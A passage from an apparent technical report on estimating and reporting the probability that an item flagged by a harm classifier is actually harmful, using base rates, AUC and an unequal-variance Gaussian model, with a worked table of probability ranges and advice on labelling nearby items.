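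Asking a model the same question many times does not replace labels either. On the balanced dataset, ten judgements of the same item carried as much information as one to two independent ones, because a model that misjudges an item tends to misjudge it every time. When a latent-class model treated the repeated judgements as independent, its 95% intervals for the false-acceptance rate missed the true value in all 42 combinations.

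### Reporting a range

An operator who still has to assume a base rate and an AUC can report how much the probability depends on them. The unequal-variance Gaussian model needs only three assumptions for an item whose rank among benign items is known: the base rate, the AUC and the ratio of the two standard deviations. The calculation takes a few steps:

1. Choose a plausible low, middle and high value for each assumption.
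2. For each combination, find the harmful mean $\Delta = \Phi^{-1}(\text{AUC})\sqrt{1+\sigma^2}$ and put it into the unequal-variance formula to get the LLR at the item's benign rank.
3. Add the log prior odds and convert the result to a probability.
4. Report the lowest and highest probabilities along with the middle one.

The table does this for an item that outscores all but one in 10,000 benign items, at a base rate of one in 10,000. $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of harmful scores divided by that of benign scores.

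| AUC | $\sigma = 0.8$ | $\sigma = 1$ | $\sigma = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.4% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| 0.95 | 1.6% | 3.7% | 5.6% |
| 0.98 | 4.8% | 6.7% | 6.3% |

If the base rate could be anywhere from one in 20,000 to one in 5,000, the full range is 0.2% to 13%. Reporting only the middle value of 3.7% would suggest far more precision than the operator has.

Some decisions are the same across most of this range. An operator using the 1% flagging threshold from the earlier cost example would flag this item under 22 of the 27 combinations. None of the 27 makes harm more likely than not, since that would take a likelihood ratio of about 10,000 and the highest in this table is about 720. The operator could safely send the item to a reviewer but would have no grounds for banning the user automatically.

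Flores and colleagues similarly recommend evaluating medical classifiers by averaging performance over every base rate between a lower and an upper limit, instead of picking one. The limits should reflect how the operator got each number. If the AUC comes from a test on the same datasets as the training data, Fomin's results suggest extending its range down by at least another 8 to 16 points. An AUC of 0.83 with equal variances would give this item a probability of 0.6%. The Gaussian shape is also an assumption, and heavier tails or benign look-alikes could push the probability outside the range.

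Labelling items with scores close to this item's narrows the range more directly. If reviewers labelled 200 such items and found seven harmful, the estimate would be 3.5%, with a 95% interval from 1.4% to 7.1%. At a million items a day, collecting those 200 might take two or three days.
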